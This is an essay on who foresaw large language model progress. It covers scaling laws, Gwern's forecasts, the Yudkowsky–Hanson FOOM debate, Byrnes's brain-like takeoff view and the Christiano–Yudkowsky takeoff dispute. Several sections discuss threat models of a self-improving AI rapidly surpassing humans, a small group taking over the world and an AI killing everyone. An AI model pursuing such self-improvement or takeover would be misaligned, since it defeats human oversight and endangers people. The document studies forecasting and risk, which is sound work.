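# Who predicted the progress of large language models

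## GPT-3, the scaling laws and Gwern's 2020 essay

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text. In May 2020 OpenAI described one called GPT-3, which could translate, answer questions and do simple arithmetic after seeing a few examples. In November 2022 it released ChatGPT, a chat service built on a later model in the same family. Both surprised most people who followed the field, and since then several people have claimed or been given credit for predicting them. They include the researchers who had argued for simply building bigger networks; Eliezer Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, who debated the future of AI at length in 2008; Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who expected fairly steady progress; and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, for predicting the method's limits.

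Much of this comparison of who predicted what goes back to *The Scaling Hypothesis* (Gwern, 2020), an essay by Gwern Branwen, an independent writer who signs as Gwern. He argued that GPT-3 had vindicated the few people who believed in scale and embarrassed nearly everyone else. He also asked the remaining sceptics whether they had predicted such abilities in writing, which is a fair question to ask the believers too.

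### What GPT-3 was

OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, which was over a hundred times as many as its 2019 predecessor, GPT-2. The design hardly changed, and the larger novelty was how OpenAI used the model. Researchers normally trained a general language model further on thousands of examples of each task. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) left the parameters unchanged and put the examples, typically ten to a hundred, into the text that the model read before answering. They called this few-shot learning.

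On LAMBADA, a test in which the model must supply the last word of a passage, GPT-3 scored 86.4 percent with examples in its prompt, where the previous best was 68.0. It also slightly outscored systems trained specifically for the quiz questions of TriviaQA. On a set of real search questions, it scored 29.9 percent, against 44.5 for the best specialised system, and it did poorly on some tests of inference and reading comprehension. But the gap between scores with and without examples tended to widen as the models grew. This suggested that the ability to learn a task from examples in the prompt came from size itself, as OpenAI had not built in any special mechanism for it.

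The size of this jump depends on the measure. *To me GPT-3 feels much (much) closer to my mainline*, a comment in a later forum debate, puts GPT-3 one or two years ahead of the trend on Penn Treebank, an old test of text prediction. That is a break in the trend, but not a shocking one.

### Hindsight bias and the advance record

People who know how something turned out tend to judge it more foreseeable than it was and to misremember their own forecasts to match. Psychologists call this hindsight bias. Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth published the classic experiment in 1975. Before President Nixon's visits to Beijing and Moscow in 1972, they asked Israeli students to estimate the probability of various outcomes, such as Nixon meeting Mao. After the trips, they asked the same students to recall their estimates and say which events they believed had happened. Within about two weeks, roughly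 two thirds of the students remembered their forecasts as better than they had been, recalling higher probabilities for events they believed had happened and lower ones for the rest. After three to six months, more than four fifths did so, even though their reputations didn't depend on the answers.

Memory is therefore poor evidence of foresight. What counts is an advance record, a statement from before the event that anyone can check against what happened. It earns credit so far as it is

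- written, so that nobody has to rely on recollection;
- dated, in a version that really does come from before the event;
- specific enough that it could have turned out wrong;
- at odds with what other informed people expected.

People skip the last condition most often. *Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far*, which scores a 2021 scenario of AI progress, meets it by rating each forecast for difficulty as well as correctness.

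Scott Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* describes how the researcher Katja Grace surveyed 352 AI experts in 2016 about when machines would reach milestones such as writing a high school essay. Their answers held up reasonably well overall, but language abilities arrived sooner than they had expected. In a second round in mid-2022, a few months before ChatGPT, the experts did worse. They expected several language milestones to take years, but models reached them within months. So anyone who wrote in 2020 that language models were about to improve very fast was disagreeing with much of the field.

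### What the scaling laws forecast

OpenAI's own researchers have the best record of predicting GPT-3. In January 2020, four months before OpenAI unveiled the model, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) reported on many training runs, with models from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters and datasets from 22 million to 23 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token, fell as a power law in each of model size, dataset size and training compute, provided that the other two were not in short supply. Whether the network was deep or wide hardly mattered.

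| Quantity | Loss is proportional to | Effect of ten times as much |
|---|---|---|
| Model size, N | N^−0.076 | 16% lower loss |
| Data, D | D^−0.095 | 20% lower loss |
| Compute, C | C^−0.050 | 11% lower loss |

Compute is the amount of calculation used in training. With an exponent of 0.050, ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89. Halving the loss takes about a million times the compute (2^20). These gains are slow, but they are regular enough to forecast.

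With GPT-3, Brown and colleagues extended the scaling law's compute trend by two more orders of magnitude and found only small deviations from it. Some specialists had expected otherwise. Yonatan Bisk and colleagues had noted that LAMBADA scores rose little between two recent models, and concluded that adding hardware and data by orders of magnitude "is not the path forward".

The formulas predict only loss and contain nothing about translation, arithmetic or learning from examples. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged this and warned that smooth progress in loss might hide what look like qualitative changes in ability, much as smooth economic growth can hide the inventions behind it. Marcus later made the gap between predicting words and understanding them one of his main objections to the laws. Brown and colleagues thought it plausible that few-shot learning would improve with scale and trained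 GPT-3 to find out, but they published the hypothesis together with the result. *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* later attempted the harder task of extrapolating benchmark scores, with the warning that such extrapolations become much less reliable the further they extend.

Kaplan and colleagues concluded in 2020 that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about five times larger and use only twice the data. OpenAI broadly followed this approach with GPT-3, training 175 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and found instead that size and data should grow in equal proportion, which implied that the big models of the day had been trained on far too little text. They tested this conclusion with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model that used the same compute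 budget as DeepMind's earlier 280-billion-parameter Gopher but four times the data. Chinchilla beat both Gopher and GPT-3 across a wide range of tasks. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) has since challenged the confidence intervals on part of the 2022 analysis.

The correction changed the advice on how to allocate compute, but not the finding that more compute, used well, lowers the loss. It also weakened a warning in the 2020 paper. Kaplan and colleagues had calculated that their laws must break down by around 10,000 petaflop/s-days of compute, give or take a factor of ten, at a loss of about 1.7. (A petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations a second for a day.) That limit depended on giving the models so little new data.

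### Gwern's arithmetic

Gwern extrapolated the compute curve from the GPT-3 paper to models trained with more compute than GPT-3, which had used 3,640 petaflop/s-days. The curve was L = 2.57 × C^−0.048, where L is the loss and C is the training compute in petaflop/s-days.

- GPT-3: 2.57 × 3,640^−0.048 ≈ 1.73
- A thousand times the compute: 2.57 × 3,640,000^−0.048 ≈ 1.24

Both sums are right, but Gwern's comparison with GPT-2 mixes two units of loss. He wrote that GPT-3 had halved the loss of GPT-2, which he put at about 3.3. He got that number from GPT-2's perplexity of roughly 10, meaning that the model was on average as unsure as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. The base-2 logarithm of 10 is 3.32, which is a loss in bits. But the curve gives loss in nats, which use the natural logarithm. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues,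 2020) confirms this by giving the same curve in nats per token, as (C / 3.47×10^8)^−0.048, which works out to the same coefficient of 2.57. GPT-2's loss in nats is ln 10, or 2.30, so the fall to GPT-3's 1.73 is a quarter. Halving the loss would take nearly two million times the compute, according to the curve.

Even the estimate of a quarter is rough, because the two figures come from different test texts. When both models are tested on the same text, the drop in loss depends on the text. GPT-3 cut the perplexity on Penn Treebank from 35.8 to 20.5, which lowered the loss from 3.58 to 3.02 nats, or 16 percent. On LAMBADA, it cut the perplexity from 8.63 to 3.00, which lowered the loss by about half.

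This mistake made Gwern's case look weaker than it was. He asked what another reduction of about 30 percent might bring if halving the loss had brought so much. In the right units, the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 cut the loss by about 25 percent, and the next thousandfold step would cut it by 28 percent, so he had reason to expect a second jump at least as large as the first. But his projected loss of 1.24 lies well past the point where Kaplan and colleagues expected the laws to fail, and he made the projection conditional on the curve holding. He also asked what abilities such a loss would bring, and answered "I don't know."

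In a footnote, Gwern guessed that human readers would score about half GPT-3's loss. According to the scaling curve, a model would need 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute to match that. He expected this to happen in 2027 if the compute used in the largest training runs kept doubling every 3.4 months, or in about 2038 if developers waited for the price of such a run to fall to around a billion dollars. He called the extrapolation irresponsible. *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction* finds the published estimates of human performance dubious and argues that models were already better than people at this task. If that is right, matching the human loss does not mark a threshold of general ability.

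### The strong scaling hypothesis

The essay owes its influence mostly to what Gwern called the strong scaling hypothesis, and little to these sums. According to this hypothesis, once researchers have a network design that scales, such as the transformer behind GPT-3, they can simply train ever larger versions, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all the data. In the weak version, which he attributed to DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, compute matters a great deal but researchers still have to find the right algorithms piece by piece.

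Gwern uses illustrative figures to explain why predicting text could lead to something like intelligence. Random guessing gives a loss of 8 bits per character. A model that has learned which letters are common gets this down to about 5, and one that knows words and spelling reaches 3 or 4. Learning associations between words brings the loss below 3, and at 2 the model's sentences have started to make sense. The remaining errors are rare: a pronoun of the wrong gender, a character who dies and is alive again ten sentences later, ice cream that melts in the freezer. Each adds only a tiny fraction of a bit to the average loss, but a model can eliminate them only by learning something about people, objects and causes, so the last small reductions in loss require reasoning.

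Gwern admitted that this argument had never quite convinced him, since plenty of schemes produce intelligence in theory, given absurd amounts of data or hardware. GPT-3 changed his mind because it seemed to show one such scheme working at a cost of a few million dollars.

Gwern's claim to credit rests on his response to GPT-3, which by his account most researchers greeted with indifference or scorn. Within months of its release, he was arguing that models could grow to trillions of parameters on budgets of $10 million to $100 million, that the gains would justify the expense, and that large text models would become components of later AI systems of all kinds. He also saw that OpenAI's rivals had the money, staff and chips, and lacked only the conviction. Other close readers of the same evidence disagreed. For example, *larger language models may disappoint you* predicted that bigger models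 would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-3 was not, and that little would come of their abstract reasoning. Later models reason far better than GPT-3, so Gwern was closer to right. But their improvement doesn't show how much size alone contributed, because developers had by then added other kinds of training, such as practice on problems with checkable answers.

### Who deserves the credit for GPT-3

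Gwern's essay explains GPT-3 itself in retrospect and, as he acknowledges, did not predict it. The model surprised him. He had expected something nearer 100 billion parameters, and the models released between GPT-2 and GPT-3 had made him think that the curves were starting to bend. He also wrote "I was wrong and they were right" about the advocates of scaling, of whom he had been highly sceptical when he first took an interest in AI in 2004.

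Gwern names the few people he means by "they": the roboticist Hans Moravec, the neural network pioneer Jürgen Schmidhuber, Shane Legg of DeepMind, and Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei, both then at OpenAI. He gives the most space to Moravec, who predicted in 1998 that AI would advance quickly once ordinary researchers could afford enough computing power. Moravec expected a machine costing about $1,000 to reach the level of a lizard or a mouse in the 2010s and of a human some time in the 2020s. This prediction has much of what a good forecasting record needs, because it is old, it gives dates and prices, and few people believed it. One impressive success came in 2012, when a graduate student used two $500 graphics cards to train AlexNet, the image recogniser that set off the deep learning boom.

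As a forecast of GPT-3 it is much looser. Moravec was writing about cheap computers and humanlike robots, while GPT-3 cost something like $5 million to train and did nothing but continue text. Whether a text predictor ranks with a mouse is for the reader to decide, after the event. There is also the matter of selection, since Gwern picked out Moravec's curve in 2020 because it had fitted. (How much weight to put on raw computing power was one of the things that Yudkowsky and Hanson had argued over in 2008.)

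Gwern asked whether anyone had predicted, quantitatively, that this would happen where it did, and answered "Not that I know of." Kaplan and colleagues had come close to doing so for loss. There was also at least one modest forecast of the model as a product. *A postmortem of my predictions about GPT-3 from 21 March 2019* scores a list of predictions, made more than a year ahead, that gave 2020 as the year and 400 gigabytes as the amount of text. OpenAI's main source of text came to 570 gigabytes after filtering. The list wrongly expected that the training data would include pictures and that the public would hear nothing until 2021. For the abilities that made GPT-3 famous, Gwern's answer seems right. In December 2020 he added a complaint that almost no researcher would go on record about what models of a trillion parameters or more would be able to do, though he did not offer a list of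 such abilities himself.

Gwern underestimated how much scaling would appeal to other organisations. He thought it unlikely that GPT-3 would change many organisations' research philosophies, "much less kick off an 'arms race'". Within two years Google, DeepMind and Facebook were all training very large language models.

### The 2022 follow-up

*Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, which Gwern wrote in May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT, is a better test of him as a forecaster. It lists what he expected from the next two years, and he has since added his verdicts in brackets beside many of the items.

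| Forecast of May 2022 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Fear of bad publicity keeps the big firms from giving users direct access to their models | Wrong, and by Gwern's reckoning the most important miss |
| Video generation is the next thing to fall, and somebody takes on music | Right; for music he notes the firms Suno and Udio |
| Deep learning takes over the analysis of tabular data | "Largely true" in his view, though specialists in the older methods deny it |
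| The largest vision models shrug off images designed to fool them | Not shown; researchers dropped the subject |
| Models that train continuously learn continuously, without special methods | Research supports it, he says, but nobody uses it in practice |
| A successor to Gato, DeepMind's all-purpose agent, may generalise remarkably | Unknown; Google redirected the laboratory to chatbots |
| No major progress in self-driving cars | No verdict from Gwern; doubtful, since Waymo was selling driverless rides in San Francisco in 2023 |

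Gwern had expected the tech giants to keep their models behind the scenes, ranking search results and answering questions, while startups produced the striking applications. Instead, ChatGPT's popularity panicked the giants into releasing their own. Gwern does not feel bad about missing this, because he thinks nobody can predict such a "Sputnik moment". That only partly excuses him. He could not have known the month or the product, but he could have allowed for an unspecified shock by attaching a probability to his forecast instead of stating it flatly. He had also predicted at least one development that nobody expected, and he now thinks ChatGPT was it. That forecast was so loose that it could hardly fail, so it deserves very little credit. His suggestion that the surprise might come from mathematics was more informative, and events have strongly supported it, though mostly after his two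 years were up.

His worst predictions, about the arms race and the release of models, were both about how companies would behave. He did better on the technology. *Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* reports a similar impression, that the 2021 scenario's specific technical claims were generally more accurate than its claims about society.

Gwern graded his own forecasts in the bracketed verdicts, so outside checks have some value, and his page links to a third-party evaluation dated 4 October 2024. He has also revised the texts since publishing them. *The Scaling Hypothesis* now cites research from 2021 and links to his 2022 follow-up. He has added the reply "Roughly, yes", dated October 2025, beside a passage on whether GPT-3 will start an arms race. He marked that insertion openly, but other changes are undated. Anyone who wants to judge him on a particular sentence needs an archived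 copy from the time.

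## Yudkowsky and Hanson: rereading their debate on sudden AI takeoff

Gwern made his case for scaling after seeing GPT-3, but Eliezer Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson had written down their views of AI progress more than ten years earlier. Yudkowsky worked at the Singularity Institute, a small organisation that hoped to build a self-improving AI, and Hanson is an economist. They began arguing in 2008 on the blog Overcoming Bias, debated in person in 2011 and published follow-ups until 2013. In *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, the pseudonymous LessWrong writer 1a3orn (2023) searched the debate's 700-odd pages for predictions that events had since tested, and concluded that Hanson had probably done a little better.

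The debate was about takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Neither man was trying to forecast chatbots, and Yudkowsky's only comment on dates was "I don't know which decade and you don't know either". The debate is relevant to language models because each man had to explain where progress in AI comes from.

### What each man argued

Yudkowsky expected AI to "go FOOM", meaning that one system would become far smarter than anything else within weeks or hours. He pictured a small team in a basement finding a few deep insights and writing an AI that could reprogram itself. Each improvement would help the AI find the next. The gains would stay with that AI, because changing its own code would be much easier than selling the change to a system built differently. He thought that about ten insights were missing, perhaps only one or two of them important.

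Yudkowsky's best evidence was human evolution. A human brain is four times the size of a chimpanzee's and has mostly the same design, yet chimpanzees can't do science at all. Natural selection is a simple process, but it produced that difference, and a person's genetic information takes up less than a gigabyte. If a small change in design made such a large difference in ability, a programmer who found the right design might get a similar jump without first collecting centuries of human knowledge.

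Hanson agreed that machine intelligence would make the economy grow very fast, but he expected the whole economy to take off together. He argued that most tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users. In his view, people dominate other animals because language let them accumulate culture, so a group with somewhat better brains, left alone in a forest, would still lose to everyone else. He also argued that new technologies appear in many forms and then converge on a standard, after which improvements spread easily. In 2011 he added that AI succeeds when hardware becomes cheap enough "to implement old methods more vigorously", which is very nearly what AlexNet did a year later.

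They also disagreed about method. Hanson distrusted retrodiction, which is fitting a theory to known events, because people can't tell a real fit from one they have unconsciously arranged. He preferred ideas that had already made successful predictions, which for him meant mostly economics. Yudkowsky was willing to reason from brains and evolution, using theories that nobody had tested by prediction.

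### The surprise test

For each disagreement, 1a3orn asked whose believer would have been more surprised by what happened next.

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc, a hand-built database of facts, a promising route to AI? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
| Which comes first, AI or emulated human brains? | AI | Emulations, by a small margin | Yudkowsky, slightly |
| Can AI systems easily share what they have learned? | No | Yes, as designs converge | Hanson |
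| Do improvements to one AI project help others? | Rarely | Yes | Hanson |
| Do algorithms matter much more than compute? | Yes | No | Hanson |
| Does AI need accumulated human knowledge? | Little, with the right design | A great deal | Undecided |
| Do simple designs generalise widely? | Yes, by his later account | No, by Yudkowsky's account | Undecided |

Yudkowsky was most clearly right about Cyc. Its builders enter facts by hand, such as that Bob works as an engineer, and a program draws conclusions from them. Yudkowsky proposed replacing every English name with a meaningless symbol and seeing what the system could still do. The chess computer Deep Blue would play as well as before, but Cyc would turn out to contain almost no knowledge of the world. Hanson thought Cyc's knowledge base was spectacularly large and expected serious AI efforts to import it. By 2011 he conceded that it might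 have the wrong content or format, and today's leading models don't need it.

The point about emulations matters less. Emulations are detailed brain scans run as software, and they look about as distant now as they did in 2008. But Hanson had thought them only slightly more likely to come first, and both men gave very wide ranges of dates.

Hanson's three-to-two lead means little, because the two questions about sharing are nearly the same. The test also has a weakness that Hanson warned about. He and Yudkowsky rarely gave probabilities, so a reader who already knows the outcome has to decide what each view implied, and hindsight can bias that judgment. The test works best where the two men plainly contradicted each other, as they did about Cyc and compute.

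1a3orn thinks Hanson's advice on method was good, because economic reasoning led him to expect, correctly, that designs would converge and advances would spread, while Yudkowsky's inferences from evolution and skull size were mostly wrong about compute. That seems fair as a judgment about the structure of the industry. Economics was less helpful for predicting which technique would succeed, as Hanson's enthusiasm for Cyc shows.

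### Do advances stay in one place?

Yudkowsky had argued that even two AIs of the same design would struggle to share knowledge. If each saw an apple and formed its own concept of it, their thoughts would in effect be in different languages. 1a3orn answers that most of the field now uses one design, the transformer, and that engineers routinely take what one network has learned and reuse it in another. For example, they attach language models to image models, and merge two versions of an image generator by averaging their parameters.

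Several commenters thought this verdict was backwards. One pointed out that developers nearly always train a new language model from scratch, and doubted that two such models could exchange anything except their outputs. Another, cfoster0, cited research in which averaging also worked for language models, but only those that had shared the early part of their training. The first commenter replied that this condition rules out most pairs. Commenters also disagreed about whether improvements to one system help others. A better transformer helps with speech, images and text, but Yudkowsky may have meant what a system learns about how to think, and one model's progress in reasoning doesn't automatically pass to rival models.

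Yudkowsky's claim about minds swapping concepts holds up better than the verdict suggests. But the debate was about whether one project could keep its lead, which hardly depends on whether rivals copy a model's insides, train on its outputs or read its developers' papers. Rivals do catch up quickly. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long models that anyone can download take to match the scores of earlier proprietary ones. On 3 December 2026 the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177. The research group Epoch AI, using its own index of ability, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months.

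Hanson expected advances to spread this way. That doesn't rule out FOOM, because a three-month lead would be more than enough for a system that needs only weeks or hours to take off.

### Compute and the 1996 desktop

Yudkowsky's worst prediction was about hardware. His "rough estimate" in the debate was that a 2008 desktop computer could probably run a mind about as smart as a human's, and that a 1996 one might be enough. He thought a superintelligent designer could manage with much less. He also rejected Moravec's method of using computing power to predict when AI would arrive, a method the futurist Ray Kurzweil shared.

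The compute used in the largest training runs then doubled about every six months from 2012 to 2020. A commenter put the growth over that period at more than 10,000-fold, compared with a 44-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency on one standard measure. 1a3orn notes that even a startup that prides itself on frugality now buys machines that would have been the most powerful in the world in 2008.

One commenter defended Yudkowsky by arguing that researchers in 2008 might have taken many years to invent GPT-3 if somebody had sent them modern chips, but could have got a long way with their own hardware if they had received the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer. 1a3orn admitted preferring the paper, but answered that AlexNet's main components already existed and that its creators' great advantage was running them on graphics chips. 1a3orn also asked what important system had worked without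 a lot of compute.

Another commenter noted that a laptop can run a language model once someone else has trained it. But the models that fit on a laptop in 2023 were far weaker than the best ones and did not keep learning after training, while Yudkowsky had been talking about a human-level mind on a machine 15 years older.

His estimate could still be true, because it concerns what the best possible program could do, and failing to write that program doesn't refute it. In 2021 he attributed the field's dependence on compute to the "cognitive limitations of the researchers". He may be right, but if so, the estimate is useless for forecasting what actual researchers will build. Anyone who had relied on it in 2008 would have looked for progress in the wrong place.

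### Would either man have expected GPT-3?

Hanson's emphasis on accumulated knowledge looks prescient now that developers train models on much of what people have written. An apparent counterexample is AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 system that learned to play Go at a superhuman level without studying human games. Yudkowsky took it as proof that centuries of human expertise were dispensable. Hanson replied that his view had always allowed for narrow tools to progress quickly. 1a3orn leaves the question open, arguing that nobody knows which kind of system matters more for general intelligence, but notes that Google's paper on its PaLM 2 language model credits more people for the data than for the architecture. For language models, at least, Hanson's view holds up better, because even with newer kinds of training they still start from human text.

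It is much harder to credit Hanson with expecting a system like GPT-3. A commenter called Algon objected that Hanson's view implied deep learning couldn't work, because Hanson thought intelligence would need custom engineering for many separate skills. 1a3orn replied that the verdict on Cyc already covered this. But Hanson had gone further in the debate, predicting that AIs able to use Cyc would arrive well before AIs able to use ordinary human writing. He also called it "pure fantasy" that feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture could produce human-level intelligence. The Cyc prediction, one of the few precise forecasts in the debate, was wrong about how machines would get human knowledge, though Hanson was right that such knowledge would matter.

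Yudkowsky has claimed credit on this point. In a 2021 discussion with the researcher Richard Ngo, he said that Hanson "did not think something like GPT-3 should exist". He recalled arguing that people can design cars although evolution gave them no "Car Design Cortex", which suggests that one general mechanism can serve many purposes. 1a3orn searched the debate for "car", "automobile" and "cortex" and could not find the argument. According to the nearest passage, an AI as good as a human at biology research would need a whole mind, one that could learn many other jobs too. This is a prediction that such an AI would have broad abilities, but not that its design would be simple.

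Yudkowsky did not quite claim to have predicted GPT-3 either. He told Ngo that simple networks had generalised more widely than he had argued *complex* ones would, and that reality was therefore even further from Hanson's view than his own was. In written comments that September he said more plainly that deep learning had "scaled and generalized much faster and earlier than the picture I argued". So he may deserve credit for being closer than Hanson on generality, although he was surprised too, while the outcome on compute favoured Hanson.

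A commenter on the rereading gave Yudkowsky a clear advantage on short timelines and very general designs, and Hanson a clear advantage on compute, huge investment and large projects that sell their output to the world. Yudkowsky's advantage on timelines has more to do with Hanson's error than with Yudkowsky's accuracy. Hanson had estimated a timescale of about 300 years after asking researchers how far their fields had come towards human ability and whether progress was speeding up.

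### How far to trust Yudkowsky's judgement

This record matters to people who rely on Yudkowsky's judgment about the dangers of AI. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Ben Garfinkel (2022) argued that they should give his estimates no more weight than those of any other clever person who has thought about the subject for a long time. Garfinkel listed some of Yudkowsky's bad forecasts and said that he had picked them for being bad. In 1999, aged about 20, Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology capable of wiping out humanity to exist by 2010. In 2001, he thought his team would probably build a superhuman AI around 2008 or 2010.

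Garfinkel considers the FOOM scenario another case of extreme confidence on thin evidence. The argument from the genome, for example, may show that a short program could match a human mind, but such a program might still need enormous computing power, in which case insight would not be the main obstacle. Garfinkel also describes Yudkowsky as entertaining growth of twenty orders of magnitude in little more than a week, but the passage quoted in Garfinkel's footnote is milder. In it, Yudkowsky allows some years to reach a critical point, then an improvement of two to six orders of magnitude before the AI obtains nanotechnology, and more after that.

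Gwern replied that he was amazed anyone could think a decade of deep learning had vindicated Hanson. He said that very simple, general designs, a few dozen lines of code long, had taken over whole fields, whereas Hanson had favoured many small specialised systems. That is a strong point about generality, but Gwern also listed "OOMs more compute" (orders of magnitude more) among the things Yudkowsky had foreseen, which is very hard to reconcile with the desktop of 1996. Gwern added that Yudkowsky had been almost alone in the 1990s in worrying about AI, and that many researchers had since come to share his concern. Garfinkel accepted that Hanson had been too keen on Cyc and on separate modules. He answered the point about other researchers with a comparison: someone who gives a 50 percent chance of nuclear war isn't shown to be well calibrated when a crisis raises everyone else's estimate from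 near zero.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had a similar argument with Yudkowsky in a 2009 podcast, where he said that for all he knew human-level AI might be thousands of years away. In *On being wrong about AI*, Aaronson admits the mistake but points out that Yudkowsky expected somebody to discover a revolutionary "key" to intelligence, and nobody did. The scaling of neural networks surprised them both. In 2014 it occurred to Aaronson that training a chatbot on all the text on the internet could make it far better, but he assumed the experts had some good reason for not trying.

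Aaronson still knows of no principle from which he should have predicted the boom. He blames himself for demanding evidence only from people who expected dramatic change, and not from those who expected things to stay much the same. By that standard Yudkowsky did better than Aaronson, because he took the possibility of dramatic change seriously when few others would, though he was wrong about how it would come about.

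### Why the central question is still open

None of this settles whether a takeoff will be sudden and local, because no AI has yet gone far beyond human ability in all areas. The evidence so far does count against a small team in a basement causing one. AI projects now cost billions of dollars, and Paul Christiano has argued that nine people taking over the world with AI looks, if anything, less plausible than it did at the time of the debate.

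Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, still defends the "brain in a box". He believes that language models are the wrong kind of system and will never become superintelligent, so that their steady, expensive progress says little about takeoff. His evidence is the human cortex, which he describes as a fairly uniform learning algorithm. The same brain design, without modification, produced farming, science and rockets. Once researchers discover how it works, he expects the following:

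- one gaming graphics card will be enough to train a human-level AI from scratch;
- getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence will take up to 30 person-years of research;
- that step will last two years at most, and possibly no time at all.

Byrnes attributes the short final step to a difference in how language models and brain-like systems learn. A language model gets to a useful level quickly by imitating human text, but it is unclear how imitation would take it much further. A brain-like system would have to work everything out for itself, as AlphaGo Zero's successor AlphaZero did with board games, and would continue past human level by whatever means it had used to get there. Unlike Yudkowsky, Byrnes doesn't think a sharp takeoff requires the AI to improve itself.

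Byrnes concedes that lucrative technologies rarely make sudden leaps that could have come years earlier. To show that an important idea can stay hidden despite large rewards, he cited the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem then unsolved. Its proof came in November 2026, with the help of AI. Simple ideas may still take a long time to find. But Byrnes's expectation that language models would remain everyday research aids, comparable to search engines, now looks wrong.

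The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objects that a weaker version of any new method would come before the complete one, which would give the world some warning. Byrnes answers that takeoff would be gradual only if some bottleneck took a long time to remove even after the method clearly worked, and he can't see what that bottleneck would be. He guesses that AI of this kind is 5 to 25 years away, so his version of Yudkowsky's forecast could go untested until 2050.

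## Christiano and Yudkowsky: the 2021 exchange and the mathematics olympiad bet

Paul Christiano wanted a test much sooner than 2050. Like Yudkowsky, he expects AI to become extremely powerful, but he thinks the effects will probably appear in the economy first. In 2018 he made this testable by predicting that world output would double over a complete four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. In September 2021 Yudkowsky went through Christiano's essay passage by passage in a group chat, and over the following weeks they looked for nearer-term predictions they disagreed on. They ended up with one usable bet, on whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school students.

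### The four-year doubling

World output now doubles about every 25 years, growing a little under 3 percent a year. Doubling in four years takes growth of 19 percent a year, and doubling in one year takes 100 percent, so even Christiano's "slow" takeoff would be much faster than current growth. Scott Alexander reports in Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that Christiano put the chance of a fast takeoff at about a third.

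Christiano reasons that whoever builds a very powerful AI could have built a slightly worse one a little earlier, and that this earlier AI would already be very valuable. Investors would therefore fund it, and developers would quickly make any easy change that greatly improved it. Few such changes should be left by the time AI can transform the world.

In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), the transcript of the chat, Yudkowsky accepts that a slightly worse AI will come first but denies that it must have much effect. He notes that a nuclear pile fizzles out when its neutrons multiply by a factor of 0.999 but runs away at 1.001, and that nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95 percent of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. He also expects regulation to keep weaker AI out of the economic statistics, since designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day achieves little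 when approval takes months. He mainly expects economic growth of about 5 percent a year until an AI kills everyone.

They also disagreed about the step from chimpanzees to humans, which Yudkowsky had used against Hanson in 2008. Christiano answered that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so a small change could still bring a large gain in those abilities. AI companies, he argued, constantly select for usefulness and would not leave such a gain unused. This persuaded Alexander to give the chimpanzee example less weight. The argument assumes that developers can find the gain once they have a reason to look, which Yudkowsky doubts.

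### AlphaGo, transformers and GPT-3

Yudkowsky's examples of recent jumps included AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. In Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, a transcript from the following week, Christiano argued that AlphaGo was close to the earlier trend. Go programs had improved by about one stone (a unit of handicap) a year since 1980, and AlphaGo was four or five stones better than the programs of four years before. Its successor AlphaZero added about eight more stones, which he estimated put it five or six years ahead of the trend. Within hours he recalculated using Elo ratings and changed his best guess to ten years ahead. AlphaZero was rated about 3,200 points above the 2012 programs, which would have taken 16 years at the trend rate of 200 points a year, and DeepMind had taken only about five.

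Yudkowsky suspected a "hindsightful metric", one picked after the fact because it made AlphaGo look predictable. Christiano replied that his graph dated from 2014, before AlphaGo. That is a good answer about the trend, but his estimate of the jump had nearly doubled in a morning, so the same history can be read as either smooth progress or a leap. Christiano also pointed out that few people had invested in Go before DeepMind did, and he expected far fewer surprises where serious money was at stake.

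Yudkowsky suggested the transformer as another case of one key insight, for text prediction. Christiano thought big surprises were becoming rarer, because new ideas in deep learning increasingly improved performance no more than a modest increase in model size would. When Yudkowsky asked how anyone would measure the change people felt between GPT-2 and GPT-3, Christiano answered that a hundredfold increase in spending was a lot, and that GPT-3 was "still really dumb".

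Gwern took Yudkowsky's side in the online comments because the loss curves don't forecast particular abilities. He asked the commenter he was arguing with for a link to somebody who had said in 2018 that few-shot learning would arrive at roughly GPT-3's scale, and the commenter could not supply one. Christiano offered to forecast revenue, jobs or any benchmark Yudkowsky chose. The offer was fair, but it could only produce a record from 2021 onwards, so it could not support Christiano's claim to have found GPT-3 unsurprising.

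### Records imagined in hindsight

Yudkowsky treated news as evidence for or against Christiano's view, but he was judging it against his own idea of what Christiano believed. In *Christiano and Yudkowsky*, a later transcript, he counted one item in October as "an iota of evidence" for Christiano. In November he said that EfficientZero, a program that learns Atari games, would falsify Christiano's view of current AI if the reports were true.

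Christiano lost patience when Yudkowsky wrote of the sort of person who believed Hanson in 2008 and was then surprised by AlphaGo and GPT-3. He said that GPT-3 was much closer to his own expectations than to Yudkowsky's, and that he was not relying on "track records" that were "imagined in hindsight". He argued that anyone who wanted that kind of credit should have made predictions in the past, and should certainly be willing to make some now.

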